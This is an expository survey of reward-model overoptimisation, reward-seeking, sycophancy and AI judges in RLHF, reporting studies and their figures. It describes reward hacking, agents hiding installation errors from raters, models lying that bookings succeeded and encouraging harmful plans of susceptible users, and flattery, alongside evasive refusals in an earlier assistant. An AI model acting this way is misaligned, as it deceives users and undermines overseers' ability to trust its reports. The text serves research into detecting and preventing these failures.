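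Suppose a model can give three answers to a question. The vague answer has a reward model score and a quality of 0, the clear one has 1 for both, and the padded one has a score of 3 but a quality of −2. The reference policy gives the vague answer 50% of the time, the clear one 49.9% and the padded one 0.1%. Under that policy, score and quality have a correlation of 0.95, which looks excellent. The best policies under different penalties are as follows.

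| Policy | Padded answers | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 1.1% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| β = 0.5 | 8.8% | 1.07 | 0.63 |
| β = 0.2 | 97.8% | 2.96 | −1.93 |

The penalty works at β = 1 but fails at β = 0.2. A policy that always writes a text that the reference policy writes with probability ε receives a penalty of β log(1/ε), which is 6.9β for the padded answer. The penalty grows slowly as ε shrinks. If the reference policy were a thousand times less likely to write the padded answer, the penalty for always writing it would increase by only another 6.9β.

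The guarantee a KL penalty provides therefore depends on how fast the reward model's largest errors grow as they become rarer. If the errors under the reference policy follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then a policy with KL divergence D from the reference policy has an average error of at most σ√(2D). This limit is one standard deviation at a divergence of 0.5 and 5.3 standard deviations at a divergence of 14.

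There is no such limit when the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error falls only slowly as its size grows. Suppose the chance of an error larger than M is 1/M. A policy could keep writing as before 99% of the time and spend the other 1% on texts whose scores are at least a million points too high. This would add 10,000 points to its average score at a divergence of only 0.08. With the β of 0.05 that Stiennon's team used, the penalty would be 0.004 points. Nearly all the text is unchanged, so its quality is no better than the reference policy's. By choosing still rarer texts, the policy could reach any average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. This is an extreme case, because real reward models give finite scores to texts of limited length, and capping the scores would bring back a limit.

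### Remedies and how researchers tested them

Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes goes to the root of the problem, because it supplies labels where they are missing. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their own formula. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the gains add up to

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(a-b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,(a-b\log d)+b\,d\log k$$

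With the earlier values of a and b, four stages would raise the gold score at d = 7.4 from 1.48 to 3.53. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that distances add across stages, but the study tested neither assumption. New labels also don't remove the overestimation that comes from selecting on random errors.

Using an ensemble of reward models, and lowering the policy's reward where they disagree, takes less human time. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) report that earlier studies found a benefit, but that a policy can still exploit any mistake the models share. In their own test they used three reward models, each smaller than usual to keep the total size comparable. On Reddit summaries, the ensemble did worse than a single reward model with all four policies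 they tried. A policy with 2.8 billion parameters wrote summaries that beat the human-written ones 38% of the time when trained with the ensemble, compared with 64% with the single model. On general instructions, the ensemble did better than the single model, but both policies performed about as well as they had before reinforcement learning.

Two methods from 2026 leave the reward model alone and change how the policy learns from it. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that similar answers should have similar quality. If a small change to an answer makes its score collapse, the high score was probably a mistake. They therefore steer training away from narrow peaks by charging the policy for a steep gradient:

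$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi)-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

J is the average score, φ the policy's parameters and γ the strength of the penalty. The extra calculation raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly matters because generating the answers takes over seven seconds.

On general instructions, a three-billion-parameter policy trained with the gradient penalty beat the reference answers 59% of the time, compared with 53% for a KL penalty and 44% for no protection. The judge was GPT-4.1 Nano, an OpenAI model that had also supplied the preference labels. A more convincing test used school mathematics problems, where answers could be checked for correctness. During training, a small language model marked the solutions with access to the right answer. Without protection, the policy learned to get high marks by using stray brackets and invented formatting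 tags, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with the gradient penalty.

A reward model can be wrong over a wide, flat region, for example by overrating all long answers, and the penalty could then steer the policy towards the mistake. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not observe it.

Ono and colleagues look instead at the sign of the training signal. In the algorithm they use, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's *advantage* is its score minus the group's average. A positive advantage makes the answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable, so an error that flips the sign trains the policy in the wrong direction. The reward model's final layer computes the score as a weighted sum of features. The smallest change in those weights that would flip the sign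 for answer j is

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

where A_j is the advantage, h_j the answer's features and h̄ the group's average features. The method multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ_j, with ε for the size of change it guards against. An answer with an advantage of 0.5 and features 10 units from the average has a Δ of 0.05. At an ε of 0.02 it keeps 60% of its advantage. At an ε of 0.1 the factor is −1, so the method treats the sign as wrong and reverses it.

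With a one-billion-parameter policy on Reddit summaries, this raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 21% to 60%. For a 1.5-billion-parameter policy it made no real difference (66% against 67%), and a rival method reached 78%. On general instructions, ordinary training made both policies worse, while the new method improved them, from 38% to 49% and from 48% to 51%. The ground truth was a gold reward model for the smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones. The method still needed the KL penalty. When the researchers made the penalty very weak, quality collapsed with or without the method.

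These gains depend heavily on the baseline. Ackermann and colleagues also trained a one-billion-parameter policy of the same family on Reddit summaries and scored it with the same gold reward model. Ordinary training with a carefully tuned KL penalty won 62% of the time, slightly more often than Ono's remedy and about three times as often as Ono's baseline. The set-ups may differ in other ways, but some of the remedy's apparent benefit could come from comparing it with a poorly tuned baseline. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings by its gold win rate. A developer working with real people has no gold model and would need new human ratings for each setting.

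### Policies that aim at the grader

A policy can find the reward model's errors by trial and error, but a capable language model can also reason about how its work will be graded. Meinke (2026) distinguishes this *reward-seeking* from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. A simple game-playing agent that spins a boat in circles for points is reward hacking, even though it has no concept of reward. A language model is reward-seeking but not reward hacking if it considers faking a test result and decides against it because a grader would probably notice.

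A policy that seeks the grader's approval behaves like one that pursues the intended goal whenever the grader rewards the right thing, so an accurate reward model doesn't expose reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell the two apart. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards one behaviour and company leaders who want the opposite. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If behaviour follows the grader in both cases, the model is reward-seeking. They used training documents, although stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, because a capable model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

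Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model has promised a supervisor that it will be honest, but can finish only by breaking that promise. A late version broke it 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% after reading that it rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In coding tasks, the researchers used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average over 14 tests, later versions again sided more with the grader, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed little.

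Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In the open model gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The graders in these documents were automated graders for code, not models of human preference. The trend in o3 was also stronger in some tests than in others. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

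The covariance formula for the KL penalty also suggests why such a trait could spread. If a share p of a policy's answers show some trait, then weakening the penalty changes that share at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}}-\bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where the last two terms are the average scores of answers with and without the trait. Suppose a trick earns one extra point in a single training environment, and working out what the grader rewards earns 0.2 points in every environment. Trained in that one environment, the policy picks up the trick faster. Across twenty environments the trick is worth only 0.05 points on average, and thinking about the grader spreads faster.

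Van der Weij and colleagues give a much more general account in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, trait selection decomposition, measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and they tested it on several models and training methods. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. The blog post *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion using a simpler mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are varied enough.

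If this is right, it complicates the usual remedy for a policy that has learned the wrong goal. Developers add more varied training situations, so that the wrong and right goals lead to different behaviour and only the right one earns reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that a policy which correctly guesses what each grader rewards would still score well in all of these situations.

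## When the people giving feedback are mistaken or influenced

In 2017, OpenAI used people's comparisons of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. The hand instead learned to stop between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on screen, and raters approved. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped raters judge depth.

The reward model was not at fault here, because it correctly predicted what raters would like. An output's score can be wrong for two separate reasons:

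$$\text{score}-\text{true value}=(\text{score}-\text{approval})+(\text{approval}-\text{true value})$$

The overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured comes from the first bracket, the reward model's errors about the rater. More comparisons shrink that bracket but don't reduce the second, the rater's own errors, so even a reward model that predicts raters perfectly would train the robot hand to fool them.

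### Raters who see only part of what happened

A person who judges an agent's work on a computer often sees a log or a final message and has to guess the rest. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what training does in this situation. Their rater sees observations o instead of the full run s. She forms a belief B about which runs could have produced them and chooses by the usual noisy-choice formula, using the average return she expects under that belief. Ordinary training assumes that she saw everything, so what it learns is how good a run looks:

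$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B\big(s'\mid o(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

where G is the true return. A run's *overestimation error* is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and its *underestimation error* is the amount by which it falls short.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the best one. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy looks better to the rater than the best policy does, and she overestimates it more. In *overjustification*, the policy is worse than the best one, but she underestimates it less because it spends effort on making its work visible. Their example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if each state always produces the same observation, a policy that maximises approval without actually being best must show at least one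 of the two failures. Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

One of their examples shows both. An agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics processors. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with error messages switched off, but if it hides a failure this way, it loses another point in this version of the example. The rater reads only the log. If the log mentions only the driver, the agent either stopped there or tried to install CUDA and hid the failure.

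The table gives the values for two cases. In one, the installation works half the time and the rater thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of concealing a failure. In the other, the installation works 10% of the time and she thinks that chance is 90%.

| Agent's choice | True value (50% case) | Apparent value (50% case) | True value (10% case) | Apparent value (10% case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
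| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the 50% case, a logged failure is worth −4 in total, and the rater also values it at −4. A hidden failure is worth −5, but the rater values the silent log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. Hiding errors therefore looks like the best choice, although logging them is better. In the 10% case, the agent should stop, but stopping looks very bad to a rater this suspicious. Training instead leads the agent to choose the installation with full logging, which usually fails, and the agent loses 3.5 points to show that nothing is hidden. So telling raters to be more suspicious isn't a general solution.

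A better idea is to tell the learning software what the rater can see. Lang and colleagues tested this with a synthetic rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Across four cases, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that included the rater's beliefs found it in three. It failed in the 50% case above because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not errors were switched off, so no number of comparisons can establish how the rater would value each kind of installation separately. The 10% case has a similar ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck. With real people, the software would also have to learn what each rater believes.

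### Raters before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured whether training a model with RLHF makes people worse at judging its answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. They hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read carefully in that time. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

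The researchers trained the reading model with two reward models, one trained on general chatbot comparisons and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. People then judged answers from before and after training on 250 questions per task, without knowing which were which.

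| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. Approval rose because raters accepted more wrong answers, and in one reading condition they did worse than chance. The raters put in no less effort. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

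Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test a student wrote. One passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program had passed 58% of them but failed the student's first test.

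*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) examines the code behind these results and casts doubt on what had looked like strong evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. The code cut the reading passages to fewer than 500 tokens before giving them to the policy. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from what was left. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The policy therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, the reward model couldn't have recognised it, and training could improve little except how persuasive the argument was.

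Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model, this time supplying the full passages, using a newer language model and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of falling as the reward rose. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model didn't learn to answer correctly, but doesn't by itself explain why accuracy originally fell. In the programming task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also missing their endings, and a limit of 384 tokens on the programs may have encouraged the dense code that students found hard to read.

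Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two conditions, so Wen's finding that raters accepted more of the wrong answers still holds. But the reward model lacked the passage that raters had in the reading task, and this caused part of the problem. We can't tell from the study how often a system trained with a properly informed reward model would learn to mislead people. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but question how much ordinary training with paid raters leads models to act on it.

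### What preference data reward

Flattery is easier to find in the comparisons themselves. AI researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model seeks approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train a helpful assistant. GPT-4 labelled each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. A simple statistical model used these labels to predict people's choices and was right on 71.3% of new pairs, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

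Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose, though not always the best. People were also more likely to choose a truthful reply. No feature changed the probability of a reply being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong tendency. A reply that wins 56% of the time instead of 50% has an advantage of 0.24 points of reward under the Bradley-Terry formula. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.05, which Stiennon's team used, the best policy multiplies the odds of such a reply by exp(0.24/0.05), or about 120. If 10% of the original model's replies were flattering and differed from the rest only in having this advantage, the best policy would flatter about 93% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of that policy, and rewarding truthfulness counteracts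 flattery when the user is mistaken. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) reports that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this amplification. To a first approximation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing replies score higher on average than the others.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether raters can recognise well-written flattery. They collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write replies that convincingly agreed with each one. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored these replies higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering reply higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also mostly preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably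 on harder misconceptions. The workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so they weren't being flattered, but they couldn't always tell which reply was true.

The link between human preferences and sycophancy in the finished assistant is less direct. Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes as Anthropic trained it by reinforcement learning. But it was already sycophantic before this training, and some kinds of sycophancy decreased when Sharma's team instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies.

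*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 saved versions of open models from five families. Raw language models rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every version with further training did. These included versions that had only learned to imitate example answers, so preference training can't be the sole cause. When the user suggested a different answer, most of the trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

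### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI gave its explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory was used, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse. It published no experiment separating the effects of these changes, so the explanation is its best judgment rather than a measured result.

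The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy, and the company went with the users' response. OpenAI has since said it will add such evaluations and block releases over behaviour problems, even when user tests look good.

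### Training on the approval of simulated users

Paid raters usually judge conversations between a model and somebody else, so the model can learn only what pleases raters in general. When the users themselves give the feedback, their messages also contain clues about how each will respond. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model does with this information. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model that its developer had already trained for safety. Language models played the users and rated the replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chat model on those with especially good or bad ratings.

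In one task, users asked for a booking, but the tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model lower when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In a therapy-like task, users wanted support for harmful plans such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage them. This took only a few rounds of training. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

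Real users of a therapy chatbot would not all reward encouragement of this kind, so Williams and colleagues divided the users into two groups. Most had descriptions that suggested they were independent, and they gave good ratings for sound advice. The others seemed gullible or dependent on the chatbot and rewarded it for agreeing with them. Even when only 2% of users were in this susceptible group, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. No single way of replying earns the most approval from both groups, so training rewards the model for telling them apart. The model still told these users apart when their descriptions did not state that they were gullible.

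This makes the behaviour hard to detect with general tests. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. The researchers also tried two safeguards during training:

- Mixing in data from safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the total. It did improve the scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.
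- Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to notice.

The researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users reward bad advice, so their experiment can't show how many real people would do so or what those people would reward. It does show that if such users exist and reveal themselves in conversation, a model trained this way can learn to identify them even when they are rare. Williams and colleagues cite Wen's study as evidence that similar effects occur with real people, but that support is weaker now that Chandna and colleagues, who include the same Carroll, have re-examined the study. The GPT-4o update is evidence from real users that training on approval can reward flattery,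 though OpenAI did not report that the model singled out susceptible people.

### Better-informed and later feedback

The white lines in the robot hand's video worked because they showed raters the one fact they lacked, the hand's distance from the object. OpenAI gave no figures for how much the lines improved the ratings. With text, the facts that raters lack vary from one answer to the next. Taking the majority view of several raters removes individual mistakes but not errors they share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* points out that shared working conditions can bias raters in the same direction, which checking their agreement won't reveal.

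Software could also give raters warnings or criticisms of an answer. Wen and colleagues note that researchers had rarely tested such help on subtle, misleading errors. They tried one warning method, a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on the model they had trained themselves. A simpler approach is to change the reward model's input. Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation before the Claude 2 reward model scored it, and the replies picked by these scores were less sycophantic.

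Another remedy is to wait until the rater knows what happened. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences of a reply before collecting feedback on it. In Lang's 50% case, a rater who later learned everything would value hiding errors at 3 points and logging them at 3.5, and so would correctly prefer logging. A traveller who rated the booking assistant at the airport would be unlikely to reward it for inventing a ticket.

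Another of Williams's tasks shows that delaying feedback briefly can make the problem worse. Simulated users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and gave some of their ratings after deciding. The researchers designed the simulation so that users who went ahead enjoyed it at first, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, so more users went ahead. Later feedback helps only if the harm has had time to appear, which can take decades with smoking.

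In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the withdrawn update, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Neither of its two accounts reports a test of this. Long-term satisfaction is also a form of approval, and Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long conversations improve. They tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm over conversations of one or two steps, but the training was too unstable to settle the question.

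## AI models in place of human raters

People are slow and expensive raters, and a fluent answer can mislead them. A language model can instead read a conversation and two possible replies and pick the better one. Researchers can then fit a reward model to these choices and train a policy against it, as they would with human ratings. They call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Lambert describes how the use of AI judges spread from labelling pairs of replies to evaluating finished models and, more recently, to scoring answers against written checklists.

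### One round of Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train a harmless assistant at Anthropic without any human labels about harm. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the company's earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. The new assistant was meant to explain its objections.

The "constitution" was a list of 16 principles in plain English. One was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

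The process starts with an assistant trained only to be helpful, using human feedback. Suppose a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The software picks a principle at random and instructs the assistant to criticise its reply and then rewrite it. In the rewritten reply, the assistant declines to help because that would invade the neighbour's privacy. Bai and colleagues repeated this step four times for each of about 183,000 prompts, then trained a raw language model to imitate the rewritten replies along with ordinary helpful ones. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten replies were still generally less harmful.

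The resulting model then writes two replies to each prompt, and another language model judges them. The judge's input is the conversation, one random principle and the two replies, labelled A and B. Its probabilities of answering "A" and "B" become the training labels, so if they are 70% and 30%, the label for A is 0.7 instead of 1. Graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones. Bai and colleagues combined 182,831 AI comparisons about harmlessness with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained one reward model on both, and trained the policy against it.

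"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" tested an AI judge that reasoned step by step before choosing between two replies. The reasoning usually settled on one reply, so the judge's probability that a given reply was better was close to 0 or 1, and the policy trained on these labels learned to give more extreme replies. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% helped. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.6 fits best when the two rewards differ by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, so training on that comparison stops widening the gap once it is that large.

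At a given level of helpfulness, crowdworkers found the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels about harm. But the test somewhat favoured the new method, because Bai and colleagues told these crowdworkers to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one, while the workers who supplied the human labels had no such instruction.

Overoptimisation still occurred with AI feedback. After too much training, the assistant became harsh with users, or answered most hostile prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. With human raters, the same change would have required new instructions and another round of labelling.

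### Early tests against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They took existing sets of human comparisons, including the Reddit summaries from Stiennon's project, and had Google's PaLM 2 label the same pairs. They then trained one policy on each set of labels and asked people to judge the policies' outputs.

| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
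|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting policy's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting policy's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (starting policy: 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| Estimated cost per label | $0.06 | $0.67 |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Part of the gain over the starting policy came from longer summaries. At equal length, the figures in the first row would be 59% and 61%.

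PaLM 2 agreed with the human label on 78% of the summary pairs. Lee and colleagues compared this with the 73% to 77% agreement that Stiennon's team had measured among people, but the 78% covers only pairs on which the human rater was confident. On the other two tasks, the best agreement was 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

The order of the replies also affected the judge's choices. When Lee and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. They therefore averaged the two results.

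*AlpacaFarm*, by Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), used AI raters to let researchers test training methods cheaply before paying for human data. It combined several OpenAI models and prompts into 13 simulated annotators. These agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%). A thousand simulated comparisons cost $12, compared with $300 for human ones. Simulated and human data ranked the training methods and models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

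### Direct scores and checklists

A judge can also score the policy's replies during training, without a separate reward model. Lee and colleagues prompted the judge for a rating from 1 to 10 and averaged the possible ratings by their probabilities:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid x,y)$$

The judge's score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability it gives each one, so a judge that gives 20% to a rating of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8 produces a score of 7.1. When a small PaLM 2 model's scores served directly as the reward, people preferred the resulting summaries to the starting policy's 74% of the time. When the same model instead labelled pairs to train a reward model, people preferred the resulting summaries 68% of the time. One likely reason is that a reward model goes out of date as the policy's writing changes, while the judge was never fitted to the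 policy's earlier writing.

An AI judge can miss obvious failures when it gives only an overall score. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, give an example in which a judge gave 100 points to both a correct Spanish translation and a jumble of several languages. When the judge was asked separately whether the text was in Spanish and whether it was an accurate translation, its average scores were 95 for the correct translation and 0 for the jumble.

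One method generates a checklist for every instruction. A language model reads several replies of varying quality, lists the ways a reply could fail, and turns the list into weighted yes-or-no questions. For each question, an AI judge scores a reply 25 times, and the method uses the average. A program helps with requirements that code can check exactly, such as the presence of a keyword. The weighted totals determine which of two replies is better, and the policy then trains on these pairs with DPO.

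Training with checklists improved a seven-billion-parameter model on all five benchmarks, while training with the same judge but no checklists made it worse on most of them. On one benchmark, the share of replies that met every constraint rose from 71% to 75% with checklists and fell to 70% without them. One ordinary reward model did much better than checklists on a test of general chat. Checklists also take a lot of computing, with eight high-end graphics processors needing about four days to grade replies to 130,000 instructions.

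Checklists can also supply the reward directly, as in Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each criterion k has a weight w_k, which is negative for something the answer should avoid, and g_k is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

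Suppose a medical answer can earn 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for mentioning a side effect and 2 for avoiding a common false claim. An answer that names the drug but omits the side effect and makes the false claim scores 5 out of 10. This kind of grading can be cheap on a small scale. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that judging cost about 12 dollars for 50 training steps. It found the largest gains on criteria about style, phrasing and format.

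### Agreement, length and self-preference

Agreement between judges and people depends on the task. Mahmoud and colleagues used three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, as a reference panel, and these agreed with medical and science experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other. Other judges do worse. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with a human panel's. A judge can also rank work much as people do but mark it more harshly. Studies cited in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models gave essays lower marks than people did and penalised minor errors that people overlooked.

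AI judges and people both tend to favour long answers. In AlpacaFarm, both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred longer replies. Picking the best of 16 replies with a reward model roughly doubled the average length, from 278 to 570 characters. Replacing people with AI judges therefore doesn't remove this bias, and comparing the judges' ratings with people's may not reveal it.

Judges also tend to favour their own answers. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) attributes this to a judge giving higher scores to text that resembles what it would write. But a strong model may favour its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with known answers and found that much of the preference was justified. The unjustified preference occurred mostly on questions the judge itself had trouble answering, and longer reasoning before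 the verdict reduced it.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had mistaken poor judging for self-preference. They compared how a judge votes on its own answers with how it votes on another model's. Only 51% of the earlier examples remained statistically significant, though these accounted for about 90% of the measured preference. Self-preference also varies between models. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), one small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points on medical checklists, while Llama models showed no strong preference for their own answers.

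### How policies exploit judges

Even a fairly accurate judge can fail once a policy trains against it. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Before training, the weak judge agreed with a reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and the stronger one on 92%.

At regular intervals during training, the researchers measured what share of the policy's newly earned credits on the criteria the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions, while with the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion or inferring a claim the answer never stated.

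The checklists caused a separate problem that a better judge could not fix. When the panel used the checklists, it preferred the answers of the policy given medical training with the strong judge on 86% of prompts. Without them, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the checklist weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 9% depended on whether its claims were true or on what it left out. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. However, the panel's overall verdicts are also AI judgements, and the comparison with human experts covered only individual criteria.

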